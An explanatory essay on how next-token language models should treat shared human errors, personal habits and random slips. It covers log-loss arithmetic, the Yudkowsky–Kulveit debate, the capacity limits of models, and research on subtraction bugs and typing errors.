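# Systematic and random human errors as targets for a next-token predictor

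## What does a next-token predictor do with human errors?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text. Engineers train it on an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, which contains false beliefs, wrong sums, misspellings and typing slips alongside correct text. How the model should handle these mistakes to predict the text well depends partly on the kind of mistake and partly on how the training works.

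### Prediction, training and sampling

A next-token predictor is any model whose training consists of predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

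Training resembles a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and is told the right letter after each wrong guess. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network so that it would have given that token a higher probability. The right answer is whatever the text contains, so if the writer typed "teh", the model is trained to predict "teh".

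People are not especially good at predicting the next word, and language models now do it better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) attributes this to the models' memory, both for earlier words in the text and for their training data. The paper notes that an English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of twelve, while the training data for Meta's Llama 3 contained as many as 15 trillion. A model predicting a person's mistake may therefore have encountered the relevant fact far more often than the person has.

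Training on plain text produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it will often produce an answer, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text, but it may produce another question if the page looks like an exam paper. Developers usually train the model further, which is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide this into instruction tuning (more token prediction, on instructions paired with suitable responses), preference alignment (training towards the preferred one of two responses) and reinforcement learning on problems that have a clear right answer. In post-training, somebody has decided which answers are good, whereas base training involves no such decision beyond choosing and filtering the text.

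How often a model reproduces an error also depends on a setting called temperature, written T. Before picking a token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives 70% to the correct spelling of a word and 30% to a misspelling. The misspelling will appear 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and almost never near 0. Lowering the temperature makes an error more frequent if most people make it. If the wrong answer has the 70%, a model at a temperature near 0 gives that answer almost every time. The lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* distinguish greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, from sampling from the learned distribution. Comparing a model's error rate with a human error rate requires samples taken at a temperature of 1,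 or the probabilities themselves.

### The training penalty and its floor

The penalty in base training is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. In the example above, the model's loss is 1.18 bits if the writer continued with "all" and 3.64 bits if the writer continued with "that". The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a model takes a large loss for ruling out something that people do write.

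Averaged over a large body of text, the log-loss splits into two parts. Let p be the true distribution, meaning the frequencies with which writers continue a given context, and let q be the model's prediction. Then

average log-loss = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) is the sum of p·log(1/p) over all possible next tokens and D(p‖q) is the sum of p·log(p/q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text. It measures how uncertain the next token remains even to someone who knows the true frequencies. This uncertainty exists because writers have real choices. No predictor can have an average loss below H(p), so it is the entropy floor. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that the average log-loss is the number of bits needed to encode the text with a code designed for the model's distribution.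 The divergence is the number of those bits wasted because the code was designed for q instead of p.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the prediction matches the true distribution, as *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves. A predictor that always puts all its probability on the most common continuation does worse than one that spreads its probability in proportion to how often each continuation occurs.

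Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, illustrate the divergence with a well-known sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers are certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators loses one bit, all of it divergence that a better model could remove. When a writer chooses freely between two equally common words, the lost bit is entropy, which no model can remove. Arora and Goyal point out that a model's loss alone doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence; to separate them, one would have to find out how uncertain people are at that point in the text.

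Researchers therefore have only rough values for the floor. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) takes the lowest average loss that any of a set of models reached on the same text and arrives at about 0.71 bits per byte (in plain English, a byte is one letter or space). This is an upper bound on the floor, since a better model might reach a lower loss.

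The floor also depends on how much context the predictor has. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) shows that the divergence between the best possible predictor with only the last few hundred tokens and the best possible one with all the preceding text is exactly the difference between their entropies. So some of what looks like irreducible noise in a short extract becomes predictable with the earlier pages. This matters for errors because one writer's peculiarities show up only in that writer's other text.

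### An error is an error against a norm

The pretraining loss is the average of −log q over the training text, and nothing in this formula refers to truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and the set of errors can be any subset. This division is added from outside and plays no part in the loss.

Text counts as an error only relative to some norm. A false statement about the brain conflicts with the facts, a wrong sum with the rules of arithmetic, and a typing mistake with what the writer meant to type. The last norm is the hardest to apply from the text alone. For example, "teh" began as a common mistyping of "the" and later became internet slang that people type on purpose, often as a joke. The same spelling is an error in a business letter but not in a joke. In both cases the predictor works from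 the text and has the same task, which is to give "teh" the probability it has in that context.

Correctness still helps prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The square root of 4 is" with the last word missing. Nearly everyone who writes such a sentence finishes it correctly, so a model that has learned the fact will have a low loss on it. How much correctness lowers the loss depends on how often writers are correct. If a third of writers make the same error in a recognisable context, a model gets the lowest loss by giving that error a probability of one third.

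The most relevant evidence on whether real models come near that ideal is about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers from models at temperature 1 and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence and checked how often that most common answer was right. For base models that replied with a word or a sentence, confidence matched accuracy well across four question sets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They argue that if a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, simply lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, so training on log-loss should already have made that correction.

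The same reasoning should apply when a model gives a popular mistake too little probability, but the experiment does not test this directly. It compares the model's confidence with the correct answers to quiz questions, so a model could pass while spreading its remaining probability over wrong answers that no human would give.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that one form of post-training, instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, systematically breaks calibration, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this damage occurs even when accuracy improves. Post-training also deliberately removes some human errors. Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate factual errors in their training text, and that post-training then reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An assistant that corrects a myth is therefore weak evidence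 about what its base model predicted where people repeat the myth.

A model can also make errors that it didn't learn from people. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, none of which anyone had presumably ever believed. They prove that even if the training text contains no errors, a well-calibrated base model will produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts that appear too rarely in that text for it to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays there wrong. These errors come from the model's lack of knowledge, whereas human errors are already in the text, so predicting them is part of the model's task.

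### Whose error is it, and does it come back?

People often sort errors into systematic and random ones, but this combines two distinctions. The first is whether many people make the same error in the same place or only one person does. The second is whether the same person would make the error again in the same situation or it just happened once. An error can be unique to one person and still recur every time that person is in the same situation.

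A systematic error is one that recurs under the same conditions, which makes it predictable. It is a shared error if many people make it and a personal habit if it is peculiar to one person. A slip is a passing error that the same person would usually not repeat. Personal habits and slips are both idiosyncratic, meaning not shared, but habits are much easier to predict because they recur.

| Error | Who makes it | Does it recur? | Kind |
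|---|---|---|---|
| "We use only a tenth of our brains" | many people | yes | shared error |
| "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem | many people | yes | shared error |
| One writer's constant "neccesary" | one person | yes | personal habit |
| A single "teh" for "the" | whoever is typing | usually not | slip |

The misconception that people use only 10% of their brains spreads as a sentence that people hear and repeat, sometimes attributing it to Albert Einstein. In fact, practically all parts of the brain have a function and are in use nearly all the time. A model's training text can contain the false sentence many times in nearly the same words, along with corrections of it.

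In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, each person reaches the wrong answer independently. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but most people want to say 10 cents, and according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a majority of students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton did. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People get 10 cents by subtracting the dollar from the total, and the same shortcut will produce a new wrong answer if the prices change. A predictor that had only memorised "10 cents" would miss that new answer.

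A writer who always spells "necessary" as "neccesary" is also predictable, but only to a predictor that has some of that writer's earlier text in its context. On the first page, the predictor should give the misspelling the small probability it has among writers in general. After the misspelling has appeared three or four times, the predictor should give it most of the probability. The floor for this word is then lower because the context contains more information.

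A single "teh" is hard to classify as systematic or random. Many typists have swapped those two letters, so a predictor can learn that "teh" is a far likelier typo than "hte" with a stray "q" in it. But the preceding text gives little indication that the typo will occur at this "the" rather than the next one. Research on typing and speech suggests that such slips are not entirely random.

This raises two questions, both at issue when the AI-safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jan Kulveit disagreed about what predicting human text requires. The first is which errors a predictor must model in detail to achieve low loss, and which it can cover with a small constant probability. The second is whether it must have the right answer in order to predict the wrong one. In the bat-and-ball problem, a model could reach "10 cents" in at least two ways. It could subtract a dollar from $1.10, as people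 do, without 5 cents appearing anywhere in its computation; this is emulation. Or it could solve the problem correctly and then work out how a person would go wrong, which is compute-then-distort. If both methods give "10 cents" the same probability, they have the same log-loss.

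## Is predicting an error harder than making it?

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, and he used human errors as one of his examples. (GPTs are the family of language models that includes OpenAI's GPT-4.) He was responding to the common argument that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A later newsletter post, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, sets out to refute the same belief, and its writer admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

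### The exchange of April 2023

Predicting text can take more ability than producing it. Yudkowsky's clearest example, which doesn't involve mistakes, is a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet, where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to pick primes and multiply them. A model predicting the line is given the product first, so it would have to factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large numbers. Yudkowsky adds that a rapper may spend an hour on a verse, while the model has to predict each token of it in one pass through its layers.

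Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person's error is harder than making it, because an outsider must know the person well enough to tell which error is coming. An actress playing that person has to guess the errors and perform them, and guessing correctly does not mean that she is equally prone to error herself. In his most extreme example, someone told to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. That prediction would be an astonishing feat, even though saying the word takes no effort. He concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

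Jan Kulveit replied the next day. He agreed that learning to predict internet text doesn't stop at human ability, but he thought parts of the reasoning were confused or wrong. Human brains also predict their own sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as unlimited a task as predicting all text. In his view, people and GPTs differ in what data they predict and in the limits on their resources. Both face what he calls "a problem of cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error the most. Knowing what would ideally minimise a loss therefore doesn't help us much in predicting what a system will learn. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we can't infer much about their abilities from the difficulty of that task.

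Kulveit divided errors, "with some simplification", into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. Predicting a particular person's random errors, however, would be rather like predicting the lottery. He thought a limited system would usually waste resources by trying to model someone's errors in that much detail.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting the argument that imitating human text can't make an AI smarter than the people who wrote it. He had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the GPT's task. Kulveit accepted that the argument Yudkowsky was rebutting is wrong, but still thought Yudkowsky's reasoning didn't justify his conclusions.

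Later commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* kept disagreeing about this. One asked whether the post was a motte-and-bailey, meaning an argument that makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. The title is about what GPTs are, while most of the post is about the task they are trained on. Another commenter defended the post, arguing that text prediction keeps rewarding better inference after a model passes human level and that Yudkowsky needed only this point. Both seem right to me insofar as they address different claims.

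A critic of the title can be correct even though text prediction rewards abilities that no human writer has. One reviewer also said the question had lost its practical importance by 2024, because developers now add synthetic data and post-training to the prediction of human text. The question still matters for base models and for whatever an assistant retains from its base training.

Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post. He agreed that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and expected them to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he pointed out that the loss alone doesn't settle the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or by predicting what a human would say. For example, you could ask a model for the outcome of a news story, or ask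 it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans take. Christiano considered this an empirical question because he expected AI to transform society well before models came near perfect prediction. For errors, the question is whether a model uses emulation or compute-then-distort.

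Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction tells us much about a model that is far from perfect. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before you play. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption. But a player can win a third of the time without learning anything about encryption, so the difficulty of perfect play tells us nothing about that player. Similarly, predicting human text perfectly might require foreseeing "mongo", but a very good language model might never come close to doing so.

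### What each kind of error adds to the loss

Some arithmetic shows how much a predictor gains from modelling each kind of error. Start with a shared error. Suppose that 80% of the writers who finish a certain sentence give a wrong answer, W, and the other 20% give the right answer, C. If the context offers no clue about which writer is which, the entropy floor is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

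Now take a predictor that has the right answer and treats nearly all writers as having it too. It puts 95% on C and 5% on W, so its average loss is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.95) = 3.46 + 0.01 = 3.47 bits.

That is 2.75 bits above the floor. A predictor that gave the two answers equal probability would have a loss of only 1 bit, so on this sentence, putting high probability on the true answer is worse than having no information about which answer is more common.

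For slips, suppose that 95% of writers produce the right string and the remaining 5% scatter evenly over 20 different slips, so that each slip has a probability of 0.25%. The floor is now

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.0025) = 0.07 + 0.43 = 0.50 bits.

A predictor that assigns equal probability to all 21 strings has a loss of log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. Learning which string is correct and roughly how often people slip lowers the loss by 3.89 bits, to the floor of 0.50 bits. Predicting every slip would remove at most those 0.50 bits, of which 0.29 come from not knowing whether a slip will happen and 0.22 from not knowing which one it will be (the parts add up to 0.50 before rounding).

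| Text | Prediction | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 80% on W, 20% on C (the floor) | 0.72 |
| Shared error | 50% on each | 1.00 |
| Shared error | 5% on W, 95% on C | 3.47 |
| Slips | 95% on the right string, 5% spread over the slips (the floor) | 0.50 |
| Slips | 99% on the right string, 1% spread over the slips | 0.56 |
| Slips | Equal probability for all 21 strings | 4.39 |
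| Slips | 95% on one of the slips, 5% spread over the other 20 strings | 8.62 |

The table also shows that a predictor can do well with a rough estimate of how often people slip. If it assigns slips a probability of 1% when the true rate is 5%, its loss is only 0.06 bits higher than that of the best possible predictor. It must assign them some probability, since otherwise its loss would be infinite the first time somebody slipped. A small probability spread over the plausible slips gets most of the benefit.

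A predictor that treats slips as noise must still centre its prediction on the right answer, because the slips scatter around it. If the string is the answer to a sum that nobody has written down before, the predictor has to work out the sum. Learning arithmetic therefore helps it predict text with slips almost as much as it helps with clean text. In this example, finding the right string saves 3.89 bits when 5% of writers slip and would save 4.39 if none did.

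A shared error has a different effect because most of the probability belongs to the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of writers give the wrong answer, W, and 20% give the right answer, C. A predictor has these proportions but only one of the two answers, and must guess the other from 20 equally plausible candidates. Its loss rises by 0.2 × log₂ 20, or 0.86 bits, if C is missing, and by 0.8 × log₂ 20, or 3.46 bits, if W is missing. Having W therefore reduces loss four times as much as having C in this example, though having C still helps as long as some writers give it. If every writer gave W, having C would not reduce loss unless the predictor needed it to find W.

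These results mostly support Kulveit's division. A predictor that ignores a shared error has a large avoidable loss, while the loss from ignoring the details of slips is small and may be unavoidable. The size of the loss from slips depends on the slip rate, which I set high in the example above for clarity.

 At a slip rate of 1%, foreseeing every slip would save at most 0.12 bits.

### What a model with limited capacity leaves out

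The figures above are losses per occurrence of the context. Training minimises the average loss over all text, so the gain from modelling an error is its frequency multiplied by the bits saved each time. If the sentence with the shared error turns up once in every ten million tokens, correcting the overconfident prediction saves 2.75 bits each time and lowers the average loss by 0.000000275 bits per token. If learning a general fact about typing, such as that people swap neighbouring letters more often than they insert random ones, saves 5 bits at one token in a thousand, it lowers the average loss by 0.005 bits per token, about 18,000 times as much. A model can therefore gain far more from learning the broad pattern of typing slips than from learning one obscure misconception, even though the misconception is much easier to predict when it comes up.

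With unlimited capacity, a model would learn both. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out what the best possible model would learn if it could store only M bits of information about its training data. In their simplest case, the data consist of unrelated facts that all appear with the same frequency p and together contain H bits. The lowest achievable loss is then

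loss = C + p × max(H − M, 0),

where C is the loss that would remain if the model had stored every fact. Each bit of storage lowers the loss by p until the model has stored everything. This is the frequency-times-bits rule in exact form.

Real training data also contain a lot of other text, which takes up storage that could hold the facts. Gu and colleagues compare dividing up this storage to the knapsack problem, in which you fill a bag of fixed size with the most valuable contents. The best model uses each bit of storage where it reduces the loss most, so it doesn't store a fact at all if the fact is so rare that the same storage would reduce the loss more on ordinary web text. Assuming that the loss on web text falls with model size M as a power law with exponent α, they derive a threshold frequency for learning a fact that is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Larger models can therefore learn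 rarer facts.

The researchers tested this on invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these biographies with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the training text or less, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. A 70-million-parameter model still got almost no facts right after training on each biography about 3,000 times, because biographies were only 20% of its training text.

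In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, reasonably close to the theory's predicted exponent of 1.283. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger would learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in published base models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a topic appears in web text. Within each family, the larger models generally answered questions reliably about less popular topics than the smaller ones did.

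None of these experiments involved human errors. The theory should still apply to such errors, since the log-loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, and a popular falsehood takes up storage just as a fact does. It may also apply to mistakes that come from a faulty procedure. When Gu and colleagues mixed in worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, models showed the same sudden transition from failing to succeeding. The wrong method behind "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem is also a procedure, and a model may not learn it if the problems that trigger it are too rare.

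This difficulty probably doesn't arise for widely shared errors, because a large model has room to store an enormous number of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that a sufficiently trained model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the same figure and cites estimates of up to about 3.6 bits. Recording which one of a million possible wrong answers people give takes about 20 bits, or about ten parameters at 2 bits each. Rare misconceptions are the ones a large model is likely to miss.

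Memorising individual slips would be a poor use of the model's capacity, because a stored slip lowers the loss only if the same text appears again. Some evidence suggests that useless detail also reduces how much useful knowledge a model can store. In one experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, training on seven parts "junk" data to one part useful data cut the model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20, even though the useful knowledge appeared 100 times.

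A model can learn a general rule that a misspelling which has appeared several times in a document will probably appear again. This rule saves bits on every writer with a habit, so it applies as often as all those writers appear combined. Storing each writer's habits separately would also take a lot of capacity for little benefit, because most writers are rare in the training text.

### When the predictor needs more than the writer

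Yudkowsky's inference holds when the context contains information about the error that the predictor has to work out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between producing a text and predicting it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They begin with AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective novel, where a model has to solve the case from the evidence to predict the murderer's name at the end. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the evidence afterwards, without having to solve the case.

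In one experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a program takes a row of 32 random bits and applies a simple updating rule called Rule 30 four times. The rule turns simple rows into patterns that look random. The model gets the starting row with some bits missing and has to predict the result. The program only needs to apply the rule, but the model must also infer the missing bits from the part of the result it has already seen. They found that the model's loss reached the lowest achievable value, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of missing bits, as one would expect if the model were trying every combination and discarding those that didn't fit.

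This result supports both sides of the 2023 exchange. The model learned to do something the program generating its data never did, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. But each additional missing bit multiplied the computation required, so a model with fixed compute would soon be unable to go further, which is Kulveit's point about cognitive economy.

The extra inference can also take little computation. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. They showed the models only part of the table. The best strategy was to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, and the trained models reached the loss this strategy would give. A predictor does something similar when it infers from earlier pages that a writer misspells "necessary" as "neccesary",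 which the writer can keep doing without any such inference.

Inferring who is writing can also help predict shared errors. In the 80/20 example, the floor was 0.72 bits because the predictor couldn't tell the writers apart. Suppose earlier sentences separate them into two equal groups, one that always gives W and one that gives it 60% of the time. The floor falls to 0.49 bits for a predictor that can use those sentences. A person who believes the misconception writes it down without needing to know that other people believe something else. The predictor has to estimate who is writing and what that kind of writer believes, the part of the task that Yudkowsky considers hardest.

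The order of a text also affects how hard it is to predict. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called titotal argued that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like humans, and that the chess program Stockfish would still easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the record of a game names the winner first, a good predictor has to take the result into account when predicting each move.

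Finzi and colleagues tested a related case by training models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. The games were harder to predict with the position first, but by their measure the models learned more structure from them. Something similar happens when a page of sums begins with the teacher's mark. After a mark of two out of ten, the predictor should expect mostly wrong answers, but to use that clue fully it needs some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

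Yudkowsky's inference fails if the context lacks the information needed to predict the error. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) formally states that once a model's internal representation captures everything the preceding text reveals about the next token, no other representation of any size can achieve a lower expected loss. If a typist hits the wrong key for reasons that left no trace in the text, a vastly more intelligent predictor has the same minimum expected loss of 0.50 bits as an ordinary one. Its intelligence may help it reach that minimum but can't lower it.

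Sometimes the context determines the next token, but no practical model can work it out. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but they look random to any predictor that can't factor the product. Finzi and colleagues argue that what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power. When they trained models to predict the result of running the cellular automaton Rule 30 for eight steps, the loss reached its theoretical minimum, but it stayed above the minimum when the models had to recover the starting row from the result. Some slips could likewise depend on the preceding text in ways too complicated for any real model to use, which would make them noise in practice.

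The "mongo" example combines all of these difficulties. A predictor that treated the word as five random letters would lose 23.5 bits on it, and one that gave it a probability of 20% would lose 2.3. Saving 21 bits is a lot for a single word, but the case occurs perhaps once in the entire training text, so it barely affects the average loss. The necessary computation might be beyond any model people could build. The speaker's social media history may also contain too little information for any predictor to give "mongo" a 20% probability. Ordinary slips of the tongue and keyboard are far more frequent and fall into recognisable types, so how well a model could predict them depends on how people come to make them.

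## How random are the errors that look random?

Researchers who study human error usually separate errors of knowledge from errors of execution. The linguist Stephen Pit Corder made this distinction for language learners in *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (1967). A learner who writes "he goed" throughout an essay is following a rule, and the error shows how much of the language the learner has worked out so far. The same learner may also drop a word because of tiredness or excitement, which doesn't reflect their knowledge of the language. Corder called the rule-governed cases "errors" and the lapses "mistakes".

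The psychologist Donald Norman, in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. A familiar action can take over from the intended one, as in William James's story of absent-minded people who went to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, undressed and got into bed. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) explicitly distinguishes slips, in which the plan is fine but its execution fails, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Reason's "mistakes" are therefore closer to Corder's "errors" than to Corder's "mistakes".

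Reason did not consider slips random. He pointed out that every January banks can expect many cheques dated with the old year. Nobody can say who will write them or on which day, but the type of slip and its approximate frequency are predictable.

### Subtraction bugs that come and go

Errors that look careless can also come from a consistent procedure. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found in 1978 that many of children's wrong subtraction answers fit what they called bugs, which are small changes to the correct procedure, such as a missing step. As Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory*, saying that a child has a certain bug means predicting both which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. One bug in borrowing across zeros, for example, gives 98 for 305 − 117.

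Burton's diagnostic program, Debuggy, analysed the work of thousands of pupils, and *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports a total of 76 different subtraction bugs. Other researchers found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. VanLehn distinguishes these bugs from slips such as 7 − 3 = 5, which experts also make. He reports that slips are commonly considered noise in human information processing.

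The researchers had assumed that a child's bug would be as stable as a bug in a program, and Brown and VanLehn write that they first reacted to contrary evidence with "shock and disbelief". *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that some pupils had the same bug when retested two days later, and that a few bugs lasted six months. Other pupils switched from one bug to another between tests or during a test, which VanLehn calls bug migration.

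He traces one case to textbooks that introduce borrowing with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. With three columns, these are different columns, and a pupil who has learned both descriptions gets stuck. For 365 − 109, borrowing from the next column gives the right answer, 256. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, and not reducing any column gives 266. On a single test, one pupil skipped the reduction on three problems, did it correctly on two and used the leftmost column on seven, and also made a few slips.

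This behaviour falls between a systematic error and a slip. The pupil gets stuck at the same point every time but does not always respond in the same way, so a predictor that has seen the earlier answers could narrow the next one to three candidates. It could do somewhat better than guess among the three, because this pupil's choices came in runs. Brown and VanLehn call such a bug "systematic and yet not stable". Their theory, in which children repair a procedure that has broken down, implies that a pupil will switch only among repairs to the same breakdown. VanLehn says they predicted migration before anyone had evidence of it, although the 1980 paper already mentions anecdotal cases.

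In one study that VanLehn cites, 49% of third-graders had stable subtraction bugs, compared with 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. The proportions with no bugs were 19%, 39% and 60%. The remaining pupils, whose errors were harder to classify, made up 32%, 34% and 27%, so their share fell much less with age than the share with stable bugs.

Errors in algebra follow a similar pattern. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* reports that many bugs were unstable and that the stable ones tended to be infrequent. Diagnoses were more stable with rule-space analysis, which classifies pupils by the skills they seem to have mastered. This suggests to me that where a pupil has trouble may be more stable than what the pupil writes there.

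The bug catalogues also leave many errors unexplained. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs built to diagnose subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children were probably switching between bugs, and others may just have been careless. A program that looks for one consistent procedure would have difficulty with either.

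### What the question and the earlier text can predict

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer a more precise way to divide up errors in *Noise* (2021). Their subject is numerical judgements, such as prison sentences and insurance premiums, where many people judge the same cases. They measure error by squaring the distance between each judgement and the correct value, then averaging. This splits into

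mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

Bias is the average error the judges share. Level noise is the variation in how severe judges are overall. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting personal reactions to particular kinds of case, such as one judge's unusual harshness towards shoplifters. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times, for example because of mood or fatigue.

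Suppose teachers mark essays out of 100, with a bias of 6 points, level noise of 4, stable pattern noise of 5 and occasion noise of 3. The mean squared error is 36 + 16 + 25 + 9 = 86. Even without knowing the correct mark, a predictor that has seen only the essay can learn to predict the average mark teachers would give it, which removes the 36 from bias. A few of the same teacher's earlier marks show whether that teacher is generous, which can remove the 16 from level noise. Removing the 25 from stable pattern noise takes more of the teacher's earlier marks, on similar essays. The 9 from occasion noise will remain unless something in the text indicates the teacher's state at the time.

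| Part of the error | Example in marking | What a predictor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Teachers on average mark too high | The question alone |
| Level noise | One teacher is stricter than the others | A little of that teacher's earlier marking |
| Stable pattern noise | One teacher is harsh only on long essays | That teacher's earlier marking of similar essays |
| Occasion noise | The same teacher would mark lower when tired | Usually in neither the question nor the earlier marking |

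These sums don't apply directly to text prediction, where the penalty is log-loss, but the classification does. A shared error resembles bias, and a personal habit resembles level noise or stable pattern noise. A pupil who always goes wrong when borrowing across a zero shows stable pattern noise, because other problems don't trigger the error. A slip is mostly occasion noise. Even occasion noise can depend on what came just before. Kahneman and his co-authors discuss research in which asylum judges were less likely to grant a request after granting the previous two. A predictor with those decisions in its context could use them to predict the next one.

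How widely an error is shared also depends on the population. *An Analysis of Middle-School Math Errors Across Schools* compared pupils at three schools and found that errors were similar across schools on some problems but not on others. Earlier research had found that the distribution of systematic errors at one school did not significantly match that at others. For some problems, a predictor may therefore need information about the pupil's school as well as the question.

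### Slips take a small number of forms

A predictor that can't tell when a person will make a slip may still predict the slip's form well. Frederick Damerau, who worked on automatic spelling correction, found in 1964 that over 80% of the spelling errors he examined consisted of one wrong letter, one missing letter, one extra letter or one swapped pair of adjacent letters. For a five-letter word with no repeated letters, only 285 strings differ from the correct spelling by one of these changes, compared with almost 12 million possible five-letter strings. A predictor can therefore cover most misspellings of a word with a tiny fraction of the strings a person could type.

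Hand movements narrow the possibilities further. Many wrong letters come from a key next to the intended one, according to Timothy Salthouse's 1986 review of typing research. If typists hit wrong keys at random, the keys immediately to the left and right would produce at most 8% of wrong letters (2 of the 25 possible). Most swaps involve letters typed by different hands, probably because one hand can get ahead of the other. In "teh", for example, a touch typist presses "h" with the right hand and "e" with the left. Typists also double the wrong letter, as in "bokk" for "book". David Rumelhart and Norman reproduced this error in a 1982 computer simulation of typing.

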